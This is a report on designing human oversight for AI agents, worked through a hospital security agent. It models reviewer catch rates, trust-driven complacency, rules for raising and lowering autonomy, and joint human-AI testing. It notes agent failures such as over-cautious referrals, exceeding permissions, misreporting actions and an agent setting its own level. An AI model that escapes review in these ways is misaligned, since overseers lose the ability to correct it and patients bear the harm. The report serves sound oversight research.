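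Finally, an expected loss is an average. A loss of £1,000 per action sounds bearable, but here it comes from a 2 per cent chance of a disaster, possibly a death, and many people would refuse to put a price on a death. So the hospital should combine the comparison with a gate that limits how often the agent's mistakes take effect. If it tolerates at most one wrong disconnection of the server in 1,000, an agent that fails 2 per cent of the time needs a reviewer who catches 95 per cent of its mistakes. A reviewer who catches only a third would save money but still leave patients in too much danger.

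### Reviewers who block correct actions

A reviewer can also stop the agent when it is right. Let f be the share of correct actions that she blocks and B the loss from blocking one. Approval is then cheaper only when

p·L·d > c + w + (1 − p)·f·B

Because most of the agent's actions are correct, even a small f can matter a lot. *EduPanel* (2026) gives figures for both kinds of error from a study of an AI that rates teaching videos. Experts caught 44 per cent of the mistakes researchers had planted in its ratings and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of its correct ones. They caught 55 per cent of the large mistakes but only 29 per cent of the small ones.

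At the same rates, a reviewer for the intensive-care server would prevent £440 of harm per action. Subtracting £315 for her time and the delay leaves £125. Requiring her approval would therefore be worthwhile only if wrongly blocking a disconnection cost less than about £1,280. Leaving ransomware on that server could easily cost more, and the hospital would then be better off, on average, without this reviewer.

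Judging videos differs from judging network traffic, so these rates don't carry over. But they are a good reason to measure both how often an analyst accepts wrong requests and how often they reject correct ones, because if a hospital tests only with wrong requests, an analyst who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

### When trust lowers the catch rate

Trust affects the comparison indirectly, through the catch rate, because people who trust an agent have less reason to check its work. In Lijo's model, this is true even of a perfectly sensible reviewer. She needs five minutes on average to find a mistake if there is one. Fixing it takes ten minutes, and missing it wastes ten hours. If the agent is wrong 2 per cent of the time and she knows this, it is worth checking for about four minutes, and she will catch about 58 per cent of the mistakes. If she believes the agent is wrong only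 0.2 per cent of the time, checking won't seem worth the time, and she will catch none.

Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer that checked short reports written by another AI. Each report contained nine figures. When he told the reviewer that the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per report than when he gave it the true rate, and the share of reports in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5 per cent. The experiment involved no people, so it is stronger evidence for the model's logic than for any claim about analysts.

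In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. They often missed the defects while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran only generic checks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review is a rational response when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. They may well feel remote to a security analyst who has never been inside the intensive care unit. However, most of the evidence on oversight comes from people reviewing suggestions, and researchers have rarely checked whether it holds for agents that act over long periods.

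Suppose the server's reviewer starts with a catch rate of 0.6. Approval then costs the hospital £715 per action: £400 in missed mistakes and £315 for the review and the delay. After some quiet months she trusts the agent more, and her catch rate falls to 0.2. Approval now costs £1,115, while letting the agent act alone would still cost £1,000. Autonomy is now the cheaper option, although the agent is no better than before and the hospital's expected loss has risen from £715 to £1,000.

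Mohsin and colleagues' formula is most misleading here because it treats more trust as a reason for more autonomy. In this example, trust has made approval useless without making autonomy safe. Bienefeld and colleagues' proposed rule for intensive care, to consider letting a reliable AI work alone if staff can't control it, carries a similar risk if the hospital sets the reliability threshold too low.

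If neither level is good enough, the hospital can improve the agent. With a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, letting it act alone would cost £250 per action. But if people still review its work, improving it may not reduce the number of mistakes they miss. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who knows the failure rate checks less as the agent improves. This saves her time, but the same number of mistakes gets through until the agent is so reliable that she stops checking.

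The hospital can also improve the review, for example by showing the analyst which patients depend on the server, but it should test whether this works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The quality of review can matter more than the quality of the agent. *READY or Not* (2026) calculated how much work companies would have to send to human reviewers to reach a given reliability. When it lowered the assumed success rate of review from 90 to 80 per cent, the average share of cases sent to a person rose by 23 percentage points. Of 496 policies, 311 sent every case to a person, which amounts to not deploying the agent.

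The remaining option is to keep the agent at decision support and let analysts decide. This can still be risky. If analysts make the wrong call on 3 per cent of such disconnections, the hospital loses an average of £1,500 per disconnection, more than if the agent acted alone.

### Who is better at which case

Choosing between the analyst and the agent therefore requires knowing how good each is, and an average for the whole task may not be enough. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a rule sends each case to either a person or an AI. It proves that the rule makes as few mistakes as possible only if it can distinguish the cases where the person is more likely to be right from those where the AI is.

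The rule can't do this if the person relies on information that the system doesn't have. Suppose the agent judges 80 per cent of server alerts correctly. Half the alerts happen during maintenance, and the analyst, who has spoken to the engineers, gets 95 per cent of those right. She gets only 60 per cent of the others right. An ideal rule would send her the maintenance alerts and leave the rest to the agent, for an overall accuracy of 87.5 per cent. But if the maintenance schedule isn't in the system, the rule can use only her average of 77.5 per cent. Because that is lower than the agent's 80 per cent, the rule never sends her an alert, even during maintenance, when she would almost certainly be right.

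Fixing one autonomy level for all server alerts has the same limitation as the rule. In this example, the hospital can easily fix the problem by loading the schedule into the system and then treating maintenance as a separate task. Other knowledge, such as what a nurse has just told the analyst on the phone, is harder to load. Nalisnick and colleagues also point out that a rule that tracked a person's expertise closely enough might make the person unnecessary.

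They conclude that when the person knows things the system doesn't, it is more natural to combine the two judgements than to give the case to one side. Requiring human approval does this crudely, since the action goes ahead only if the agent and the analyst agree. A system could also weight their verdicts by how accurate each has been in the past. Suppose the agent thinks a server is infected, the analyst thinks it is healthy, and infected and healthy servers are equally common among the alerts. If their errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, the chance of infection is 54 per cent based on her average record, but only 17 per cent if it is a maintenance night. The system therefore needs her reason for disagreeing as well as her verdict.

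Combining human and AI judgments works less well when both are based on the same evidence, because the system may count that evidence twice. Nalisnick and colleagues combined an AI's image classifications with those of real people who had seen the same images, and the AI with the most accurate confidence scores never produced the best combination. Their result on delegation is mainly mathematical. It assumes that the person's and the AI's confidence is accurate on average within groups of similar cases, which is hard to verify, and it deals with labelling rather than acting. But if real analysts and agents fall short of this assumption, deciding who should act will hardly be easier.

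### A decision table

For each task, the hospital can read down the following table and stop at the first row that applies. The "limit" is the highest rate of harmful mistakes that the hospital will tolerate for that task.

| Situation | Level |
|---|---|
| The agent exceeds the limit even with a reviewer whose catch rate the hospital has tested | Decision support at most, until the agent or the review improves |
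| The agent stays within the limit only with a reviewer, or review prevents more harm than it costs | Human approval, or human veto if waiting is expensive and reviewers stop enough mistakes before the countdown ends |
| The agent stays within the limit alone, review costs more than it saves, and someone can undo a mistake in time | Execute and inform |
| The same, but telling someone about each action wouldn't reduce the harm | Fully automated, with regular checks of the results |

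The intensive-care server, with a limit of one wrong disconnection in 1,000 and a catch rate of 0.6, belongs in the first row. The office workstation belongs in the third row if the hospital can tolerate a 2 per cent failure rate there.

People's judgements mostly inform the limit and the estimates of harm in this table. Nurses and doctors can help estimate the loss from a wrong action, and whoever is responsible for patient safety sets the limit. Analysts can estimate how long a review takes and what an infection does in the meantime. Both groups can point out information the agent lacks, such as the maintenance schedule. The failure rate, the catch rate and the share of correct actions that reviewers block should come from tests.

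Trust ratings help the hospital decide what to test, but they don't belong in the table as a separate score. If analysts believe the agent fails far less often than it does, they are likely to catch a smaller share of its errors, and the hospital should plant some errors to check. If analysts trust the agent too little, they may block correct actions or spend too long on each request.

Staff may also refuse a level that the table allows. The hospital can accept this and work out what it costs. At 40 isolations a month, requiring approval for office workstations would cost at least £1,640 more than letting the agent act alone. That could be a fair price while the team gets used to the agent.

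## Raising and lowering the level during the work

When a hospital fills in a decision table, it sets each task's autonomy level based on what it knows that day. Some of that may later stop being true. The analyst may have forty alerts open, the agent may have made two mistakes in the past few hours, or the supplier may have updated the model. Adaptive autonomy lets the level change during the work in response. A designer has to decide what triggers a change, who may make it and how everyone else finds out.

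### Triggers and authority

The phase of the work is the easiest trigger to plan for. According to *Adapt and Overcome*, designers can set the level for each phase by how formal the procedures are and how predictable the tasks are. Recent failures and low confidence are good reasons to lower the level. Workload is harder to use. A swamped analyst takes longer to approve actions, which is a reason to let the agent go ahead without waiting, but she is also less likely to notice its mistakes. Her workload makes her approval less useful without making the agent more accurate, so calling in a second analyst is usually better than raising the level.

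A person can order a change in the autonomy level, or software can make it. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes software that responds to task demands and software that infers a person's fatigue or engagement. Such inferences are risky in a security team, because an analyst who has stopped typing may be exhausted or on the phone with a hospital ward.

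Several recent designs make it easier to lower the level than to raise it. In *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026), lowering the level needs no authorisation, but a human must authorise every increase, and the agent never sets its own level. Similarly, in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), a human can take control from the robot without its agreement, but control returns to the robot only if both agree. The model also penalises switching, so a small advantage isn't enough to justify a change.

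Changing the AI's level of autonomy during the work may hurt performance. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) studied people who played chess together with an AI and could swap roles with it during the game. Their moves were worse after a swap. The swap may have distracted them, or they may have swapped because they were already in trouble.

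The team also has to know the current level. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends recording the level for each kind of work in a shared file with a version history. In its example, an agent installs routine software patches alone but needs a human-approved plan before it changes the login system, and the team later reviews both decisions against the record. A file suits decisions that last for months, but if the level changes at 3 a.m., the analyst needs to see the change on the screen she is using and probably hear an alarm too.

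### An experiment with a changing level

Few studies have tested adaptive autonomy on real people. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with agents and argued that researchers often neglect adaptability. Salikutluk and colleagues (2024) report one direct test in *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace*.

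Fifty people aged 18 to 34 played a computer game in which they and a robot unpacked boxes in an office. Books went on a shelf, documents into labelled folders and rubbish into a bin. Only the human could pick up documents and only the robot could fetch labels, so they had to cooperate. A new box arrived if one of them answered the doorbell in time, but the human saw only part of the room and could miss the doorbell.

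Ten people played with each of five versions of the robot, for three rounds of eight minutes. With no autonomy, it followed commands and stood idle when it ran out of work. With low autonomy, it asked what to do. With moderate autonomy, it suggested an action and waited for a yes (human approval). With high autonomy, it changed tasks by itself and told the human (execute and inform). The fifth version, the adaptive robot, moved between these levels.

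Five factors set the adaptive robot's autonomy level: its confidence, the consequences of failing at the task, its estimate of what the human was doing and could see, whether it or the human was better at the task, and whether its plan required the human to do something different. For example, the robot brought a label if it was confident about which colour the human needed, and asked if it had little idea.

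| Robot's autonomy | Average score | Books | Folders | Rated intelligent (1–5) | Rated capable (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 206.0 | 24.4 | 15.8 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Low | 197.4 | 23.0 | 15.6 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| Moderate | 203.3 | 25.5 | 14.8 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| High | 210.9 | 25.1 | 17.0 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Adaptive | 220.0 | 25.4 | 16.6 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

Teams had the highest average score with the adaptive robot, and the paper's abstract says they performed best with it, but none of the differences in score was statistically significant. A book or folder earned five points and a piece of rubbish earned one, so by these averages teams got about 210 points from books and folders with either the adaptive or the high-autonomy robot. The adaptive robot's nine-point lead must have come from rubbish, which the researchers had told participants was less important.

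Teams accepted significantly more deliveries with the adaptive and high-autonomy robots than with the other three, because those two robots could answer the door without waiting for permission. People rated the adaptive robot the most intelligent, but only its lead over the robot with no autonomy was significant. On average, they rated it less capable than three of the robots with fixed autonomy levels.

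Lowering an agent's level by making it ask may work poorly, because people left most of the robots' messages unanswered. The low-autonomy robot sent 2,181 messages in 30 rounds, about one every seven seconds, and people reacted to 27 per cent of them. The high-autonomy robot sent messages only to suggest that the human do something else, and people answered about 15 per cent of the time. Some had been concentrating and missed the messages, some disliked reaching for the mouse, and several resented suggestions about their own work. People accepted 42 per cent of the adaptive robot's suggestions, compared with 66 per cent of the moderate robot's. The lower rate could even be a good sign if the adaptive robot asked mostly when it was unsure.

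Salikutluk and colleagues wrote the adaptation rules after a pilot study with nearly the same game, an advantage that an agent in a new job wouldn't have. Mistakes also did little harm, because when the robot brought the wrong label, people usually found a document to go with it. The researchers suggest that adaptation could help more where there are more ways to fail, which is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

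### Keeping trust sufficient

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose using trust to trigger changes in the autonomy level. Their proposal is meant for emergency crews, who may have to work with robots they have never seen before.

Before a mission, the crew would answer a survey about their trust, learn where the robots tend to fail, and agree in writing on when the autonomy level will change. Because people don't want to fill in questionnaires during a rescue, software would then estimate trust from proxies such as how often they override a robot, how close they stand to it, how quickly they make decisions and what they delegate. Sensors could add heart rate or gaze. Each robot would keep one estimate of how much its teammates trust it and another of how much it should trust them.

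The software would then compare these estimates with the trust that the next task requires. A drone flying near civilians requires much more trust than a slow rover mapping an empty building. The aim is sufficient trust rather than as much as possible, an approach Webb and Hunt call "satisficing". If trust is too low, the robot can apologise or explain itself, or the team can lower its autonomy so that the task requires less trust. If people trust the robot too much, it can warn them about its limits.

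Lowering the autonomy level is the best of these responses because it addresses a lack of trust without trying to persuade people to trust the robot more. Apologies are more worrying because they may raise people's trust in a robot that is just as unreliable as before.

Raising and lowering the autonomy level during the work is still mostly a proposal. Webb and Hunt draw on an experiment in which 22 people each worked with two rovers in a space of about 200 square metres while the researchers deliberately interrupted communication. Changes in trust, measured by surveys before and after, correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Movement could therefore be a proxy for trust, but the experiment doesn't show that software could estimate one person's trust at a given moment, or that teams do better when a robot acts on that estimate.

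A security analyst doesn't walk around with her agent, so the hospital would need other proxies for her trust, such as how long she reads each request. These are ambiguous too, since an approval after two seconds may mean she trusts the agent, she is exhausted or the case was easy. If her reading times fall, the hospital could plant a wrong request and see whether she catches it. It shouldn't treat a rise in its estimate of her trust as a reason to raise the agent's level.

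### A promotion and demotion rule

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sets unusually specific thresholds for raising an agent's autonomy. The agent observes for at least two weeks, then spends at least four weeks proposing actions for approval. If it is more than 95 per cent accurate, it may act first and notify people afterwards. After eight more weeks with no critical incidents and over 99 per cent accuracy, it may work alone within its domain. It must also pass security checks and get sign-off at each step.

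The number of weeks an agent has worked is a poor measure of its experience. An agent that disconnected about 40 machines in four weeks and made one mistake would be 97.5 per cent accurate and pass, although its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 13 per cent. The framework also measures accuracy at this stage by how often people accept the agent's recommendations, so an analyst who approves everything gives the agent a perfect record.

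*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a rule for raising an agent's level separately for each skill, based on the share of outputs in a window that a human corrected. The skill moves up a level only if this share is below a threshold and lower than it was three windows earlier, and a human agrees. Taken literally, the rule prevents an agent that has never needed a correction from moving up, because its share can't fall below zero. The paper recognises that few corrections may mean the reviewer is inattentive, and recommends planted checks. Its small pilot didn't test the rule.

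The hospital could use the following rule for disconnecting office workstations, where it tolerates a 2 per cent failure rate. The numbers are illustrative.

| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| The agent proposes 150 disconnections in a row under human approval, and later inspection finds all of them correct | A named manager may raise the level to execute and inform |
| Three of the last 50 disconnections were wrong | Software lowers the level to human approval |
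| One severe failure: the agent endangers a patient, exceeds its permissions or misreports what it did | Software immediately requires approval for disconnecting any machine, or limits the agent to decision support if it already needed approval, until somebody finds the cause |
| The agent gets a new model, new instructions or new tools, or moves to a new network | The level returns to human approval and the count to zero |

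A run of 150 disconnections without a mistake makes failure rates above 2 per cent implausible. At 40 disconnections a month, such a run takes almost four months. But the agent starts a new run after each mistake, so an agent that is wrong 2 per cent of the time would still eventually complete one, after about 985 disconnections on average, or two years.

A technician has to inspect every machine, since an approval doesn't prove that the agent was right. The hospital should also wait a couple of weeks before counting a case. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that failures discovered after the review would otherwise count as successes. Inspections must continue after the agent is promoted, or nobody will know when three of the last 50 cases were wrong. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a proposed framework for teams that include AI, points out that such discipline becomes harder to justify but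 more necessary as AI becomes more capable.

The gap between the two thresholds keeps the level from changing back and forth. Suppose the agent could act alone whenever it had made at most two mistakes in its last 50 cases. An agent that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would hover around that limit, and its level might change every few weeks as old mistakes dropped out of the count. Under the rule in the table, its level would fall once and then need 150 cases without a mistake to rise. An agent that is wrong 1 per cent of the time would seldom lose its level through bad luck, because its chance of making three or more mistakes in a given 50 cases is about 1.4 per cent. For an agent that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the chance is 89 per cent.

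*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends considering hysteresis (a gap between the thresholds for raising and lowering the level) and faster demotion than promotion. It also says the agent shouldn't supply the history of its own level changes.

Resetting the level after every model upgrade is the most burdensome part of the hospital's rule. If the supplier updated the model monthly, the agent would stay at human approval forever. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, lowers the level only if results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. The hospital could keep the old version in service while the new one builds up its record in shadow mode.

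Some actions are too rare for any such rule. An agent that needs to disconnect the intensive-care server only twice a year will never collect enough cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* accepts that a local record, however clean, can't justify more autonomy for such an action.

Some organisations already lower an agent's autonomy automatically. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair a large cloud provider's network. If they fail too often at one kind of incident, they lose autonomy for that kind only. If failures rise across all kinds, the whole system can go back to only giving advice. Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90 per cent of well-understood incidents and take unnecessary action in less than 5 per cent of cases. The paper doesn't give the thresholds for lowering autonomy, so others can't copy the rule.

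### A promotion rule for prescriptions

Utah is testing a rule for raising an AI's autonomy level with patients. An AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a licensed practitioner authorises every renewal in the first phase. In the second phase, Doctronic checks 10 per cent of cases, and in the third it checks a random sample.

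Accounts of the first threshold differ. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* puts the first threshold at 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The difference matters because, if 250 patients in total were enough, 240 of them could be renewing blood pressure tablets, and the AI would then be allowed to renew psychiatric drugs it had barely handled.

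Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. Doctronic's physicians had agreed with 91 per cent of the AI's recommendations to renew. Counting a second physician's agreement raises the figure to 97 per cent, but the second physician looked at cases the first had not approved, so the figure could only go up. When the AI declined to renew, it referred the patient to a physician, and the physicians found 31 per cent of these referrals too cautious. One of the founders said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would be a sensible use of the data, but under the hospital's rule the tuned system would be a new version, and the count would start again.

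### How adaptation goes wrong

*Promotion on easy cases* can happen even when the task looks narrow. An agent might complete its clean run on quiet weekdays and then face its first real attack at night, or analysts may give it only the simple tickets. The warning sign is a failure rate that jumps soon after promotion. The hospital can look for the problem earlier by listing what the 150 cases were and requiring, say, 30 of them to come from night shifts. Simulated cases help only up to a point. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* gives the example of a trading program whose success with pretend money is weak evidence of how it would cope with real losses that nobody can reverse.

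*Mode confusion* means that people are unsure which level is active. An analyst may wait for the agent to disconnect a machine while the agent waits for her approval, and the infection spreads. Or she may leave her desk, wrongly thinking the agent will ask before it acts. The logs will contain requests that expired while she was at her desk, or commands that repeat what the agent has already done. A direct test is to ask her at a random moment which machines the agent may disconnect without her approval. Salikutluk and colleagues used four levels instead of the traditional ten partly because people would struggle to keep adjusting to so many.

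A *late handover* gives a person responsibility when too little time is left to act. Suppose the agent spends 40 minutes trying to confirm an infection before it asks the analyst. If the attacker needs 48 minutes to spread and the analyst needs ten to check, she will finish two minutes too late. The hospital can find such cases by comparing the time left at each handover with the time a review takes. Malik's system passes an incident to a human if one of its agents doesn't respond within a set time or if confidence is too low. The hospital should set that time limit so that the analyst has enough time left for her review.

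*An agent that judges its own fitness* can be confidently wrong. The robot in the office game sometimes misjudged which label was needed. In the pilot study, one participant with two green documents in front of them was puzzled that it wanted to bring a blue label. It is reasonable to let an agent lower its own level when it is unsure, but not to let it raise the level because it is confident. Lowering the level also has drawbacks, as Doctronic's overcautious referrals show.

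### One incident from detection to recovery

In this invented incident, the hospital's agent has completed its clean run for office workstations but still needs approval for ward machines.

| Time | Phase | What happens | Level and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:40 | Detection | The agent notices an office workstation sending data to an unknown address | Fully automated: reading logs changes nothing, and nobody could read them all |
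| 02:41 | Containment | It disconnects the workstation and tells the analyst | Execute and inform: the agent has a clean record on this task, and she can reconnect the machine in a minute |
| 02:50 | Identification | The analyst reads the evidence and declares an attack | Decision support: the agent may not know about tonight's maintenance |
| 02:55 | Containment | The agent asks to disconnect a ward workstation. The analyst rings the ward, a nurse prints the medication charts, and the analyst approves | Human approval: this is the ward's only screen |
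| 03:10 | Containment | The agent disconnects an "office" machine that actually controls the pharmacy's drug cabinet | Drops from execute and inform to human approval for every machine: a severe failure |
| 04:30 | Eradication | The analyst wipes the infected machines, using a list from the agent | Decision support: nobody can undo a wipe |
| 05:20 | Recovery | The agent proposes reconnecting the cleaned machines, starting with the ward, and the analyst approves each one | Human approval: one infected machine could restart the attack, and the medication round is at six |

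At 03:10 an alarm sounds, the analyst's screen shows the agent's new, lower level, and the system pages a second analyst. The page matters as much as the demotion because every disconnection now takes about ten minutes of a person's time, and one analyst couldn't keep up with several requests at once. If no second analyst is available at night, the delay might do the hospital more harm than another wrong disconnection would. The hospital should plan for this, perhaps by letting the agent keep disconnecting machines on its own from a short list of office machines that a person has checked in advance.

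The mistake came from an outdated inventory that listed the pharmacy machine as an office computer. Before acting, Malik's agents check whether other equipment can take over from the device. A similar check would probably have failed here, because it would have used the same inventory. The 150 cases behind the agent's promotion hadn't revealed the problem either, because the inventory was right about all of those machines.

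## Testing people and the agent together

Even if an agent completes 150 cases without a mistake and its analysts report a sensible amount of trust in it, those results do not show what the analysts will do when the agent is wrong. If the hospital relies on their approval to protect a ward, it has to test the analysts and the agent together.

### Why separate tests aren't enough

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that an agent that chooses its own steps can take more sequences of actions than anyone could list in advance, so people have to catch some of its errors during the work. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), their success depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the people are and whether their interventions work. Testing the agent alone doesn't measure any of these factors.

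People can misjudge even their own speed, so asking staff is no substitute for testing them with the agent. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster.

The hospital could instead measure the agent's failure rate and the analysts' catch rate separately and combine them, but this can underestimate uncaught errors if analysts miss more errors on the cases where the agent is wrong more often. Suppose the agent is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and analysts miss 20 per cent of the errors that the hospital plants at random. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that 2 per cent of cases end in an uncaught error. Now suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. On the easy ones, the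 agent is wrong 2 per cent of the time and analysts miss 5 per cent of errors. On the hard ones, the figures are 18 and 35 per cent. The averages are still 10 and 20 per cent, but 3.2 per cent of cases end in an uncaught error.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula:

escape rate = E(b) · E(t) + Cov(b, t)

Here b is the chance that the agent errs on a given case, t is the chance that the reviewer misses the error, and E is the average over all cases. The covariance is positive if b and t tend to be high on the same cases. Ghanem proposes dividing the real escape rate by the rate obtained by multiplying the averages of b and t, which gives 1.6 in this example. A ratio of 1 would mean the agent and reviewer fail independently. Ghanem mainly discusses AI systems that check each other's code and reports no experiment, but the formula applies equally to a person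 who checks an agent.

The hospital should test analysts on the agent's real mistakes as well as on invented ones, because in the example they miss 32 per cent of the agent's own errors but only 20 per cent of randomly planted ones.

The calculation also assumes that the hospital measured the analysts' miss rate while they could see the agent's answers. People who do well alone may do much worse after reading a wrong answer.

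### Nurses with good and bad predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, tested this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. They published the results in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025 and explained them in the AI Frontiers article. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) gives more details.

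Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. A good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others. Every case came with a display of the patient's demographics, vital signs and lab results. The researchers compared four forms of help:

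- no AI
- an AI prediction, shown as the percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data in the display
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when the predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading.

A loss of more than 100 per cent is possible because the figures measure the gap between people's ratings of emergencies and of other patients. If, without AI, they gave emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and other patients a 4, the gap would be three points. A 60 per cent gain would widen it to 4.8 points. A 100 per cent loss would close it, and a 120 per cent loss would leave people less concerned about the emergencies than about the patients who were fine.

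The annotations did little to help people spot a bad prediction. Adding them made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, a solid red bar on the screen, "swept everything else away". Annotations alone had an effect similar to the prediction's but weaker, helping people when the AI was right and hurting them when it was wrong.

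The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants judged easily without AI. Its misleading predictions on those cases led participants to mistake emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Testing the participants and the algorithm separately would have been reassuring, because one might expect people to correct the algorithm on cases they find easy. The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that participants couldn't reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, and that laziness didn't cause their mistakes.

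An average would also have hidden the problem. If people did 60 per cent better with nine predictions in ten and 110 per cent worse with the tenth, they would do 43 per cent better on average, and a hospital that looked only at this figure would probably buy the system.

The study is large for this field, but 97 per cent of the participants were students, and twelve nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would perform. A nurse on a ward can also go and look at the patient. Still, the AI provided only decision support, and leaving the decision to a person didn't protect the patients in these cases, because the advice changed the decision.

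### Testing with good, mediocre and poor AI

Morey, Rayo and Woods call their method Joint Activity Testing and have used it since 2020, mostly in projects with 20 to 30 participants. They choose cases of varying difficulty on which the AI performs well, moderately or poorly, and measure how well people do with it on each of these three kinds. They don't average across the three because frequent small gains could then hide a rare disaster.

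The hospital's security agent might perform well by correctly asking to disconnect a machine and attaching the evidence. In a mediocre performance, it might identify the infection but fail to mention that the ward has only one screen. In a poor one, it would confidently ask to disconnect a healthy machine.

The researchers also warn against fixing each failure that a test reveals and then declaring the system safe. No test covers everything, and a fix can introduce new faults. They would put more effort into helping people recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted. For example, the hospital could correct the inventory entry that led the agent to disconnect the pharmacy's drug cabinet, but it should also check whether analysts would notice the next wrong entry.

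AI Frontiers presents testing people and AI together as the only reliable way to predict real-world effects. That claim is too strong, because an afternoon-long simulation can't show how people will behave after three months of correct requests. The researchers acknowledge that their method is slow, expensive and hard to run without expertise, and they are developing software to make it easier.

### A test plan for one task

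Suppose the hospital wants to know whether human approval is safe for disconnecting ward workstations. It could proceed as follows:

1. **Collect past cases** in which a technician later established whether the machine was infected. Include good, mediocre and poor performances by the agent, and add planted errors where it has made too few of its own.
2. **Compare with no AI.** Half the analysts judge the first set of cases with the agent and the second set without it. The other half do the reverse, so the hospital gets both results for every case.
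3. **Count right and wrong requests separately.** Record how many correct requests the analysts approve and how many wrong ones.
4. **Test again after about four and twelve weeks of use.** Plant wrong requests among the real ones, with a block that stops the agent from disconnecting anything if an analyst approves one. Staff should know that this happens, but not when.
5. **Repeat the cases without AI** at the same intervals. Ghanem recommends measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch unaided, because their skills may fade.

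The hospital should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. It might require that analysts approve no more than one wrong request in 20, and that they do no worse with a poorly performing agent than alone. The nursing students would have failed the second requirement badly.

Small tests leave a lot of doubt about an analyst's long-run miss rate. An analyst who catches all 20 planted errors could still plausibly miss up to 14 per cent of errors over time. Pooling the analysts' results gives a more precise average but may hide one person who catches almost nothing, so the hospital needs both the pooled and individual figures.

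### The right amount of trust and the wrong approvals

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. The simplest measures are over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). A trust rating doesn't determine either one. In this invented example, the agent makes 100 requests to each analyst, 70 right and 30 wrong. Trust here is the number of requests the analyst expects to be right.

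| Analyst | Trust | Right requests approved (of 70) | Wrong requests approved (of 30) | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 70 | 66 | 4 | 70 |
| E | 70 | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| F | 90 | 69 | 24 | 93 |
| G | 50 | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| Average | 70 | 56 | 13 | 69 |

F trusts the agent too much and G trusts it too little. These errors cancel out in the team's average trust, which matches the agent's reliability exactly. Yet the team approves 43 per cent of the wrong requests, and F approves 80 per cent of them on a night when F works alone.

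E's problem is harder to spot. Her trust is perfectly calibrated, and she approves as many requests as D. But she approves 70 per cent of the right requests and 70 per cent of the wrong ones, so she does no better than approving seven requests in ten at random.

To find out why E approves wrong requests, the hospital can ask her to judge each case before she sees the agent's answer. Suppose she judges 24 of the 30 healthy machines correctly, but sticks to that judgement for only nine. Researchers call this share, 9 out of 24, her *relative self-reliance*. Its counterpart, *relative AI reliance*, is the share of her own mistakes that she corrects when the agent is right. E abandoned 15 correct answers after seeing the agent's, and had already misjudged the other six machines. More training in spotting infections might help with the six but probably not with the 15.

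Asking analysts for a judgement first can change the result, since Raees and Papangelis list it among the few measures that tend to improve reliance. If analysts won't take this step in their normal work, the hospital should also run some cases without it, or the test will overstate how well they use the agent.

The evidence behind these measures has large gaps. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, seven used a simulated AI, and few looked at how reliance develops over time.

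### Warning signs during use

Between tests, the hospital can look for signs that approval has become a formality. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to give people control but give them little.

Approving a request within seconds is one sign that an analyst isn't checking it properly, at least where a proper check includes phoning the ward. The hospital should plant errors among the kinds of request that the analyst approves fastest.

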